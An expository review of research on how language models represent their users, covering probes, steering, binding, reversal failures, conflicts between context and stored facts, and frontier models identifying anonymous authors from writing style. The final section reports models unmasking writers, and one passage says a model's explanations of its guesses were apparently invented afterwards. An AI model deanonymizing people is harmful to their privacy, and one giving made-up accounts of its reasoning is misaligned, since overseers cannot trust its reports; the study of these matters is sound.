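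Belief Self-Distillation avoids this second problem because it reads the activations from the conversation alone. However, the paper compares its probes with random vectors instead of a word-count classifier, so its reading scores have no text-only baseline. With 50,000 training conversations, such a classifier might predict many of the model's beliefs well. The 89.5 percent on Reddit comments also needs a baseline, ideally from a word-count classifier trained on the same role-played conversations and tested on the same comments.

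### Whether interventions answer the objection

Steering doesn't change the text, so if the reply changes as predicted and random vectors of the same length have much less effect, a high text floor doesn't undermine the result. Garg accepts this and presents the floor as a complement to interventions, since it limits only what can be concluded from a probe's accuracy.

Together, the 2024 probes and the steering experiments support the claim that the model uses the state, but they leave open whether the state carries more information than the user's words. If the nurse writes that she has little money, the model may just register this and suggest a cheaper vet. Steering along the income direction would change the suggestion, and a probe would predict her income correctly, even though the model had inferred nothing beyond what she wrote.

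Steering also has a weakness, because a vector that makes a model write as if to a poor user may not be the one the model normally relies on. Wang and Veitch found that a thorough enough search could produce the desired change even at randomly chosen attention heads, and Belief Self-Distillation also learns its write map, B, by searching for something that changes answers. With v unchanged, the learned map did better than a random map of the same kind for 85 of 86 changes in Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that it matters where the vector enters the model, but not that the model's own inferences enter there.

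A stricter test would remove the information, as Harding's test for use does. The closest attempt was pushing the activations towards "no information" in the stereotype experiments, which had the wrong effect. The "no information" direction may represent something else, such as an introduction without personal details. Or the model may store what it has inferred in several places, as it seems to with facts about famous people, so that a push in one direction leaves the rest intact. Either way, these experiments show that researchers can add an assumption about a user more reliably than they can remove one.

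The neurons for France, India and South Korea are some of the best evidence that the model uses what it infers about its user, because the researchers found them by tracing what affected the model's own answers. But in the reported tests, the researchers turned the neurons up to produce a country that the user's message had not suggested. They did not turn them down to see whether a correct inference disappeared.

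### Changes over a conversation

Most of these methods measure the model's inference only once, but a conversation may go on for dozens of messages. In the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the probes on Llama still recovered stated attributes more than 90 percent of the time after six rounds on neutral topics. On OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy for a stated age fell to 67 percent, but the correct age group was still the most probable ending of "I think the age of this user is" in about 90 percent of conversations. The model could therefore still use the information in many cases where the probe missed it. The probe was trained only on introductions, and the activations that carry a user's age may look different six rounds later.

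Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more extreme case of this. They studied truth and ethics instead of user attributes, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a linear probe to tell the true answers from the false ones. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, the sum of

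φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)

over all the questions is positive when the probe separates them correctly and negative when it has them the wrong way round.

A short exchange in which the user declared an "opposite day" made the sum negative. The first probe might have tracked which answer the situation called for instead of which was true, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a probe that worked in both settings. They then replayed longer conversations. In one, the model's side began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by claiming to be a god. The new probe separated true from false answers to general science questions throughout, but it came to score the false answers higher for questions about the topic of the conversation.

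The change seems to depend on the model's role. When it argued both sides of a debate about whether it was conscious, the readings swung back and forth as it switched sides. The readings changed much less after stories that were clearly science fiction. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so results from small models may understate it. In some cases, the same steering vector had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

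Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and nobody has shown that directions for a user's age or income reverse in this way. Still, the results for OLMo suggest that a user probe can stop working while the model still has the information. Suppose a probe reads "works nights" from the nurse's first message and something else from her twentieth. She may have mentioned a new shift, the model may have lost the information, or the probe may have stopped working. A tester can tell these apart by training the probe on messages from every stage of a conversation and, at each stage, comparing its reading with the model's answer to an indirect question, such as what time of day would suit her for a vet's appointment.

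## Testing whether the state singles out this user

Any night nurse could produce a state such as "works nights", so researchers have to look for something more specific to the nurse in Leeds. They can test whether the model distinguishes her from the other people she mentions in her conversation. They can also compare conversations to test whether the model's state for her differs from its state for a similar user, such as another night nurse in Leeds.

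### Keeping people apart in one conversation

If the nurse writes that she works nights and her sister works days, and then asks when to book the vet, the model has to connect each schedule with the right person. This is called binding, and studies of it usually use simpler text, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". To answer "What does Ann love?", the model has to connect Ann with pie rather than jam. Such connections hold only in this text, so the model must keep them in its activations.

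Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair a binding ID, which works like a label. Pete and jam get one label, Ann and pie get another, and when the question mentions Ann, the model looks for the food with her label. In this account, a label is a vector that the model adds to its usual vector for the word:

vector at "Ann" = Ann + second label for names

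vector at "pie" = pie + second label for foods

They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, using texts such as one where Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" swapped the labels without changing the countries. The model then placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the labels at the names had the same effect, but swapping them at both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

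The labels seem to contain little about the people or things they connect. In a test with three people, where guessing would be right a third of the time, labels from a task about fruit gave 80 percent accuracy on the capitals task, and labels from a task about colored shapes gave 71 percent. A model that binds this way could distinguish the nurse from a colleague who is also a night nurse with a sick dog, because it would give them different labels. But it would give the first person in someone else's conversation much the same label as the nurse, so the label distinguishes her only from other people in the same text.

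### Three ways to find the right person

Most of these tests involved only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving the answer.

- The positional mechanism uses the place of the clause in the list. Pie is in the second clause, so the answer is the name in the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. It looks for the clause that contains "pie" and returns the name that goes with it.
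- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the token "Ann".

The pointer is necessary because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Ann" contains nothing about pie. The model therefore can't find her by searching the name vectors for "pie". It has to get the pointer first and then follow it to her name.

Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers ran a model on two texts:

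1. "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
2. "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The researchers took the vector at the final token of the second text, from a layer where the model had gathered the binding information but had not yet retrieved the answer. They then inserted it in the same place when the model ran on the first text. The model's new answer depends on which information in that vector it uses.

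| Information in the moved vector | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second clause | jam |
| Lexical: the clause with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: the token "pie" | pie |
| None that affects the answer | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the moved vector might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first text. A vector from the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but one from the next layer did. The earlier vector must have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

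In the smallest Gemma 2 model, with 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. The positional information was still present there but imprecise, so the model often chose a clause close to the right one. The other two mechanisms compensated, mainly the pointer when the answer came first in its clause and mainly the lexical mechanism when it came last.

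This can be consistent with Feng and Steinhardt, who found that moving the vectors for two people until their order reversed hardly changed the model's answers. A label could encode that a clause came second when the model read it, and still do so after researchers move the vector.

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

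The positional term is a bell curve around the expected clause that is wider for clauses in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add to the score of a single clause. The formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. The study's "95% agreement" refers to this similarity, not to the share of questions the model answered correctly. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50). The overall pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

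The researchers also put filler sentences between the clauses. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. So if a user mentions many relatives over a long chat, the model might mix some of them up, most likely those she mentioned close together.

Both studies used templates, mostly about named characters. Neither tested a user who writes "I" and describes other people, so the result may not carry over to that case. *Language Models Model Us*, a research post from 2024, suggests that training a model to be a chat assistant probably gives the current user a special role. The model might then bind facts to "I" differently from how it binds them to a name like Ann.

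Researchers could use the nurse's message about her sister for a direct test. They would swap the labels at "nights" and "days" and ask the model when each woman is free to visit the vet. If swapping labels estimated from texts about Pete and Ann reverses the answers, the model probably binds facts to its user in the same way as to anyone else. The test would be stricter if the sister had the same job, city and sick dog, because only their shifts would then distinguish the two women.

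### How much information singles out one person

Binding labels don't help across conversations, so there the content of the state has to distinguish the nurse from similar users. One bit of information can halve the number of people who fit a description. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and

log₂(8,300,000,000) ≈ 33

so about 33 bits are enough to single out one of them.

An attribute with four equally likely values gives two bits of information. Thirteen independent attributes of this kind give 26 bits, or about 67 million possible profiles. On average, roughly 120 people worldwide would share each profile.

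The 13 attributes in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* allow 2,799,360 possible profiles, since four have two values, five have three, one has four, one has five and two have six. The table shows how many people would share each profile if all profiles were equally common.

| Profile | Possible profiles | Bits | People per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 attributes with four values each | 67,108,864 | 26.0 | 120 |
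| The paper's 13 attributes | 2,799,360 | 21.4 | 3,000 |
| The same, with four related attributes merged into one | 349,920 | 18.4 | 24,000 |
| Only gender, continent, education, politics and income | 540 | 9.1 | 15 million |

The steering directions for trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, interaction style and intent nearly coincide. The third row shows the extreme case in which these four attributes always change together and so add no more information than one attribute with three values. The last row leaves out the eight attributes that describe how users think, feel or deal with an AI. Some of these, such as emotional state, can change within an hour and so do little to identify anyone.

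Unequal values lower the figures further. Education could give one bit, but with Llama-3.1-8B's 94 percent for "university" the average is only

−0.94 log₂ 0.94 − 0.06 log₂ 0.06 ≈ 0.33 bits

Averages also hide large differences between people. Someone with a rare combination of attributes might be the only person who fits their profile, while a typical user's profile might fit millions. But a state may be about someone without describing them uniquely, if something else connects it to that person.

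These limits apply to the profile, not to the activations. The activations consist of thousands of numbers and will almost always differ between two users who write different messages, but they also differ between two messages from the same nurse. To show that a state singles her out, researchers would have to find a pattern in the activations that stays similar across her messages and differs from the patterns for comparable users.

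Differences in wording can easily look like differences between people. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a model's activations for written profiles of users' tastes. The activations formed clear groups that reflected the wording of the profiles, although each group looked like a distinct type of user. When the researchers compared the groups with the genres that 1,500 of the users had mostly reviewed, the match was 0.0008 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

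### Measuring understanding by surprise

Attributes such as gender and education are only a small part of what a model might learn about someone. *Language Models Model Us* tested these first, giving GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. The model identified the writer's gender 86 percent of the time and education 79 percent, compared with 50 and 56 percent for a baseline that used only population proportions. It did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation, at 67 percent compared with 93 percent.

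The post then proposes a broader measure, on which a model understands a user to the extent that what they write doesn't surprise it. The comparison is with married couples who can finish each other's sentences. The surprisal of a token is

s = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave the token before reading it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. The proposed measure is the inverse of the average surprisal over the user's recent text. The post also asks how quickly surprisal falls as the model reads more from the same person.

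Measuring surprisal doesn't require a list of attributes, so it could register a user's humor or way of complaining. But low surprisal doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the user. If someone always writes "ok, thanks", a model with no information about them can still predict their messages easily. A better test compares how well the model predicts a user's message given that user's history with how well it predicts the same message given a similar user's history.

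### A matched-user test

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. User A is the nurse, and user B is another night nurse in Leeds with a sick dog. They are the same age, have the same education and have written roughly the same amount. Researchers give the model one nurse's history at a time and measure its average surprisal, in bits per token, on each nurse's next message.

| History given to the model | A's next message | B's next message |
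|---|---|---|
| A random user's | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| A's | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| B's | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Replacing a random user's history with B's lowers the surprisal of A's message by 0.6 bits per token. B's history can't contain anything that is true only of A, so this improvement comes from what the two nurses share. Using A's own history instead lowers surprisal by another 0.3 bits per token. Over a 20-token message, that adds up to 6 bits, so the model gives the message 2⁶, or 64, times the probability it gives with B's history.

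Testing only A's message would not be enough, because her history might simply be more informative and help to predict anyone's messages. The researchers therefore test B's message too and average the two advantages. With s(A|B) for the surprisal at A's message given B's history,

advantage = ½ [s(A|B) − s(A|A) + s(B|A) − s(B|B)]

which here is ½ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.25 bits per token. If A's history helped equally with both messages, that benefit would cancel out. A real study would need many such pairs, since two people can differ by chance in a single message.

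Part of the 0.25 bits could still come from copied phrases. If A's history contains her dog's name, Biscuit, the model can predict "Biscuit" in her next message by repeating it. Researchers can separately score tokens that already appear in the history, and take the history from earlier conversations. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to reply as particular users would, sets aside a fixed block of each user's earlier posts or messages that excludes both the reply the model has to produce and the conversation leading up to it.

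Models playing a user can copy a substantial part of the description they are given. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) had models play users after reading a short description of what each user wanted. For Llama models trained to follow instructions, the first message overlapped with the description by about 25 percent. The paper also found that models trained to write the user's side predicted real users' messages much better than ordinary assistants did, especially the first message. An assistant's surprisal at a user's message therefore depends partly on how little it was trained to write such messages, regardless of who the user is.

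One history can also predict a message better simply because they share a subject. If A's dog is vomiting and B's has a rash, A's history will help predict a message about vomiting, whoever writes it. Researchers can match the histories by subject or, more strictly, use a message about something new, such as A's tax return. This stricter test will miss some real information about A, but any advantage her history still has is more likely to reflect A herself than her dog's illness.

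The test also needs a simple text baseline. Researchers could fit a model that only counts words and word pairs to each history, then calculate the same advantage for that model. If its advantage is 0.2 bits per token and the language model's is 0.25, A's favorite words could account for most of the language model's advantage.

### Tests on real histories

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison to find out whether putting a user's past record in a prompt helps because it comes from that user or because any similar example would help. They were developing a method for choosing which records to use, and tested it on six tasks, including predicting a user's star rating for a product and writing titles for scholarly papers.

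For each record, they looked for records from other users that matched it in task, content, relevance to the current request, length and, where possible, date, but not in the user's response. For example, the match for a product review might be a review that gave a similar product a different rating. They then measured how much each set of records raised the average log-probability per token of the correct output, compared with no records.

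| Records in the prompt | Gain per token |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

Matched records from other people gave well over half of the benefit. The user's own records added 0.017 per token. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, this gain makes a 20-token text about 1.4 times as probable, far less than the factor of 64 in the invented example.

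It is unclear how much of the 0.017 difference is specific to the individual. Liu and colleagues matched records by content but did not match users by age, occupation or outlook, so some of the difference may come from the type of person. They had also trained their method to prefer records that help more than their matches do, which probably increases the difference. They left out the 12.5 percent of records for which they found no match, which could have reduced the difference if those records were the most distinctive. Because the experiment changes the text of the prompt, it measures what a user's history contributes but does not identify which internal state carries it.

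### Tests on vectors for individual users

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, worked with a separate vector for each user. Their method, LatentPersonal, runs a few of the user's past exchanges through a language model, averages the activations from the last layer, and has a small network reduce them to 16 numbers, z₁ to z₁₆. These numbers control a temporary change to the model's weight matrices:

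change = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z₁₆M₁₆

Each M is a rank-one matrix, like the update in ROME. Training sets these matrices once for all users, so only the 16 numbers differ between users, and a new user needs no further training.

To test whether a user's vector was specific to that user, the researchers kept the test questions the same and replaced the vector with another user's. They did this with five randomly chosen users and averaged the results. They also tried the average vector of all the training users. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B and measure the word overlap between the model's replies and the reference replies on a scale from 0 to 1.

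| Vector | From one exchange | From eight exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Another user's | 0.337 | 0.308 |
| The average user's | 0.379 | 0.385 |

A separately trained model with no user vector scored 0.371, so using the wrong person's vector was worse than using none. It was also worse than using the average vector. The vectors therefore contain information that differs between users and affects the replies.

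That information could still describe only the type of user. If the 16 numbers only sorted users into ten equally common groups, a randomly chosen user would come from a different group nine times out of ten. The score would then fall even though the vector contained nothing about the individual beyond their group. Chen and colleagues did not match users before exchanging their vectors, so their test can't rule this out.

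Their other results leave both possibilities open. Vectors of four numbers did about as well as vectors of 16 numbers, which might suggest a few broad dimensions. But four numbers with 256 distinguishable levels each could carry 32 bits, enough to distinguish a great many people. Their real capacity is probably much lower, because the training method adds noise to the vectors and discourages unnecessary detail. Reading more exchanges did not improve the score for a user's own vector until there were 16 exchanges, but it made the vector fit other people worse. This could mean that the vectors were becoming more individual, or only that they reflected each user's type more reliably.

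LatentPersonal also adds something to the model rather than testing a state the model already uses. It shows that activations from past exchanges differ in useful ways between users, but an ordinary chat model may not use those differences. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the relevant structure came from the model's original training or from their own training on many users.

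Other recent work on internal representations is further from testing whether a representation singles out one person. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's representations of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, with the answers that members of those groups gave in Pew Research Center surveys. This tests whether the model arranges types of people correctly, but doesn't distinguish between people in the same group. *POLAR* (2026) gives a separate result for each person. It applies an association test to a vector that represents one user, measuring whether the vector lies closer to one set of terms than to another. But many users could get the same result, so the test doesn't show that a vector singles out its user.

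Researchers could get closer to an answer by combining the two experiments on real users. They would swap vectors between users as in LatentPersonal, but only between users who match in age, occupation, education and the subjects they write about. In the original experiment, using the wrong user's vector from one exchange lowered the score by 0.079. If a matched user's vector lowered it by only 0.01, most of the difference between vectors would reflect types of user. If the drop were still close to 0.079, the vectors would probably contain something more individual.

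To check that the result didn't just reflect which messages they had used, the researchers could compute two vectors for each user from separate conversations on different subjects. If the vectors single out the user, one nurse's vector from a chat about her dog should be closer to her vector from a chat about her taxes than to the other nurse's vector from a chat about a dog.

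## When the same person is known from training, from the conversation or from both

A model has far more information about Barack Obama than about the nurse in Leeds, and it learned about him in training but about her from the conversation. If it answers questions about Obama better or worse, the reason could be either the amount of information or its source. To separate the two, researchers can invent a person and supply the same facts either through training or through the prompt. The two sources can also conflict, as when a user writes something false about a famous person, or combine, as when a model recognizes a well-known writer from a message that gives no name.

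### The same facts by two routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". In half of the test, called set A, the name always came before the description. In set B, some sentences put the name first and others put the description first, so the model had examples of facts stated in both directions. The whole collection had 3,600 sentences.

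The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the sentences, meaning they trained it further on this small set of texts, which changed its weights. They left another copy's weights unchanged and put all the sentences in its prompt. They then gave each copy a description from set A and compared the probabilities of the correct name and three wrong ones. The question itself did not list the names.

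Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on the sentences but nearly perfect when the same sentences were in the prompt. The original model, which had no information about these people, scored about one in four, which is what guessing would give.

The near-zero score is worse than guessing because the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in training, and the names in set A never had. The test shows that a description of Barrington does not lead the model to her name, and that other names compete with it. The weights may still hold information about her.

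When the sentence about Barrington is in the prompt, the model can attend from the question back to her name, but after fine-tuning, the prompt no longer contains that sentence and the model has to produce the name from its weights.

The advantage of the prompt has limits. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy in context fell considerably. On some other tests, including simple logical deductions, a smaller version of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in context than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also improved when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. In one test, the researchers wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning on these articles let the model reverse some facts that it had read in only one direction, though less often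 than with the articles in context. The other facts may have helped, since a model that has learned that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds, even if it has only read that birds include eagles.

To fix this, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training sentences and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger collection raised accuracy on the celebrity test almost to the level reached with the facts in the prompt, and above that level on some of the other tests. But the new sentences include the reversed facts, so the fine-tuned model doesn't have to infer that the director of the film is Barrington, because another model already did so with the facts in its context.

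### Why the reverse direction fails

Berglund and colleagues, who wrote the celebrity sentences, called this failure the reversal curse. ROME's edits have the same limitation.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that the transformer design does not make reversal impossible. They trained small models on made-up facts in which each person was represented by a single embedding instead of a name. The models learned some facts in both directions and others in only one, then had to reverse the one-way facts. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right person always ranked first. When the researchers instead gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained ordinary models to predict the tokens, accuracy fell to zero.

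They suggest two causes. One is that the model represents a person differently depending on the person's role in the sentence. In "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model reads Tom's name and builds a vector for him in its early layers, but it produces Mary's name in its late layers. Nothing in training forces the representation it uses to predict Mary's name to match the one it would build when reading her name. If the two don't match, what the model learns about one doesn't carry over to the other.

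The other cause is overlap between names. Let a and b be the vectors that an MLP produces for two people, and let α and β be the lists of neuron activations at their names. Training computes the gradients gₐ and g_b, the directions in which each vector would increase the error, and moves the weights the other way. If both people appear in the same training step, the vector for the first person changes by

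−η(αᵀα)gₐ − η(αᵀβ)g_b

where η is the step size. The first term is the correction meant for that person. The second is a share of the correction meant for the other one, and it depends on how far their activations overlap. If αᵀα is 1 and αᵀβ is 0.3, Mary Stone's vector also receives 30 percent of the correction for Mary Smith. ROME has the same difficulty when it edits Messi and changes Mbappé a little, so the problem is not peculiar to editing.

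To test the first explanation, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the vector for the next person instead of the tokens of the name. These models could reverse many of the facts. To test the second, they varied how many people shared each first name or surname. Performance fell as this number rose, and in deeper models it could drop almost to zero when the number reached 20. Replacing the layer that mixes the names with one that keeps them apart improved performance a great deal, but only in models that already predicted vectors. Because the experiments used artificial names and facts, they show that these two causes can produce the failure but not how much each contributes in a commercial model.

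*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looks at what changes inside a model when training does fix the problem. Some training methods hide words in a sentence and have the model fill them in. On the invented celebrities, BERT trained this way named the right person 86 percent of the time, and a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did so 45 percent of the time. Ordinary next-token training left accuracy near zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for both models when the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so the training worked only if the model had to predict names from descriptions.

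They then compared the activations at the point where the model gives its answer and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. Some distance is expected because the model is about to produce a different word in each case, and a linear probe could miss a more complicated link between the entries. Still, the result fits the editing experiments, which suggested that a model can answer many questions about a person without a single representation behind the answers.

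### What a reversal test measures

Suppose local newspapers always report that a town councillor named Anna Reed chairs the planning committee, putting her name first. A model trained on those articles might complete a sentence that begins with her name but fail to name her when asked who chairs the committee. Now suppose a user gives the model the same fact, in the same words, about a councillor in another town whom it learned nothing about in training. The model can then say both what that councillor chairs and who chairs that committee. A tester who counted a person as represented only if the model could answer both ways would conclude that it represents the second councillor but not Reed.

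The test mostly measures whether the model got the information from training or from the conversation. To check this, a tester can put the stored facts about the councillor into the prompt and ask again. If the model now gives her name, it can draw the inference, and the failure comes from how the weights store the fact. The problem rarely arises for Obama, because so many texts mention his offices before his name as well as after it.

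Passing a reversal test is not strong evidence of a shared state either, because the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained could reverse facts while apparently storing them twice. A test of whether two cues lead to the same state should therefore change the state reached from one cue and check whether this also affects answers to the other, instead of only checking that both cues produce the right answer.

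None of these studies tested whether a model that reasons at length before answering can reverse stored facts. Such a model might avoid the problem by listing likely people and checking each one in the direction it learned the fact.

### When the conversation contradicts the weights

A user can also tell the model something about a famous person that contradicts what it learned in training, for example that Michael Jordan was born in Paris. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the model then relies on the user's statement or on its training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these studies tested different situations, and compares those situations in five models.

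The questions came from PopQA, a collection of factual questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. Many of the questions, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*, have a person as the answer. Jeripity Venkata divided 450 of them into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and wrote a false answer to each. In one condition, the prompt contained the false statement followed by the question. In another, the model first answered the question in its own words, and the user then replied that a new source contradicted it. A separate test with 100 questions included an instruction to the models to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

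| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, then the question | 99% | 98% | 98% | 85% | 96% |
| After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | 95% | 95% | 96% | 85% | 64% |
| After the model's own answer, famous subjects | 72% | 71% | 95% | 54% | 43% |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 8% | 6% | 12% | 51% | 71% |

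A single false sentence was nearly always enough to make a model give the false answer. In most models, the person's fame made a clear difference only after the model had given its own answer. The instruction mattered most. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use only the document, they gave the false answer every time. They resisted the same statements when told to use their own knowledge, though Llama and DeepSeek did so much less reliably.

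Some of these comparisons change more than one thing. The message after the model's own answer included a notice that a source disagreed, which the plain prompt lacked, and this may have made the models more careful. When given no false statement, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to begin with. This probably explains part of the effect of fame, because a model is more likely to have stored the right answer about a famous subject.

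*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open-weight models on six kinds of fact, including which sport an athlete plays, who wrote a book and who founded a company. When the prompt contained a false statement, larger models kept to their stored answers more often, and the correlation with size was about 0.8 for these three kinds of fact. But many of the smaller models had no stored answers. GPT-2 and most of the Pythia models could not say who wrote any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt, so their agreement with the prompt did not involve overriding a stored answer.

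Seventeen of the 31 models were more likely to give stored answers for better-known countries, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, was not. Further training after the main phase made Qwen3 models rely less on their weights and one group of Mistral's models rely more on theirs. A fluent paragraph supporting the false statement made every model more likely to accept it.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. After reading that the capital of Poland is London, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital when the prompt had the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but gave it 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The researchers varied the wording only for capitals and gave the models plain text instead of a chat, so the size of the effect may differ for people and for ordinary conversations. But a model that repeats a false statement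 about Jordan has not lost the true one. Another prompt may bring it back, so a tester who wants to know what the weights hold should try several.

A model can also be right to follow the conversation when the name is famous. A user who writes that Michael Jordan was born in Winnipeg may be wrong about the basketball player or right about somebody else. The studies of conflict test only the first case, so a model that always kept to its stored facts would do well on them but get the facts wrong for any ordinary person who has a celebrity's name.

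The model has no stored facts about the nurse for her words to contradict, but they can conflict with its general knowledge about people like her. If she writes that she sleeps at night because she has just changed shifts, the model has to give that more weight than what it learned about night nurses. In the stereotype experiments, Gemma's state did not always reflect that weighting.

### Recognizing a writer

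In the examples so far, the text has indicated whom it is about. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, could identify her without such information. She gave it 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series and asked who had written them. The model named Piper. ChatGPT and Gemini named two other writers.

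Several checks make it less likely that the model got Piper's name from somewhere other than the text. She had switched off the memory feature and used a private mode that leaves out saved chats. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper when she sent the text through Anthropic's programming interface, which bypasses the chat application.

The subject of a text can also help identify its author, as with a column on politics and television, so Piper tried other kinds of writing. Claude named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her. The application essay was about competitive debating, which she had written about in public, so that result may not depend on style. Claude's explanations for its answers were often nonsense, and Piper thinks it made them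 up afterwards.

The model could not name friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. Given a friend's messages from a private chat group, it named Piper and another member of the group, so it was not guessing at random. A reader of the article suggested that the model might favor Piper, perhaps because she is known for this kind of test. A model that names her too readily will be right whenever she tests it on her own writing. Her tests can't rule this out because they don't show how often the model names her as the author of strangers' texts.

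Tests by other writers make it less likely that this explanation is complete. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Hanania got a model to name him from about 500 unpublished words on the *Iliad*, a subject he had not published on before. According to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle needed 1,441 and 1,132 words from two pieces of unpublished fiction, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Tom Chivers also succeeded, but he used part of a book from 2019. That book may have been in the model's training data, in which case the model needed only to recall the passage.

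*Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) describes a more surprising case, because Stevens describes having only a very minor online presence. The text was a new description of a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, on which Stevens had published almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 usually gave the right name, sometimes after encouragement. The prompt around the description was also in Stevens's own words and included a statement that the model had succeeded before, but the prompt alone was not enough for the model to identify Stevens.

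In a repeat of this test, the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, refused far more often, and its guesses were all wrong. Other people had mixed results with both versions, and some found that Opus 4.7 recognized them only when the subject matter revealed who they were. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to avoid such guesses, or the ability may have weakened. As with false statements about capitals, a wrong answer or a refusal does not establish what information the weights contain.

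### How often recognition succeeds

People are more likely to report a striking success than a failure, so these stories can't show how common recognition is. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* by giving models a single text and asking who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing to compare. The table shows the results for Claude Fable 5.2.

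| Text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Stories by authors with over a million ratings on the book site Goodreads | 15 of 15 |
| Peer reviews published by *Nature* journals | 78% |
| Comments by very active Reddit users (username) | 69% |
| Peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference | 55% |
| Research preprints (at least one author) | 46% |

The conference reviews are the strongest evidence because the model can't have read them in training. Neither the roughly 15,000 reviews nor the names of their writers had ever been public. The other texts all appeared after the model's training data ended. On the conference reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 49 percent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 22 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5 percent.

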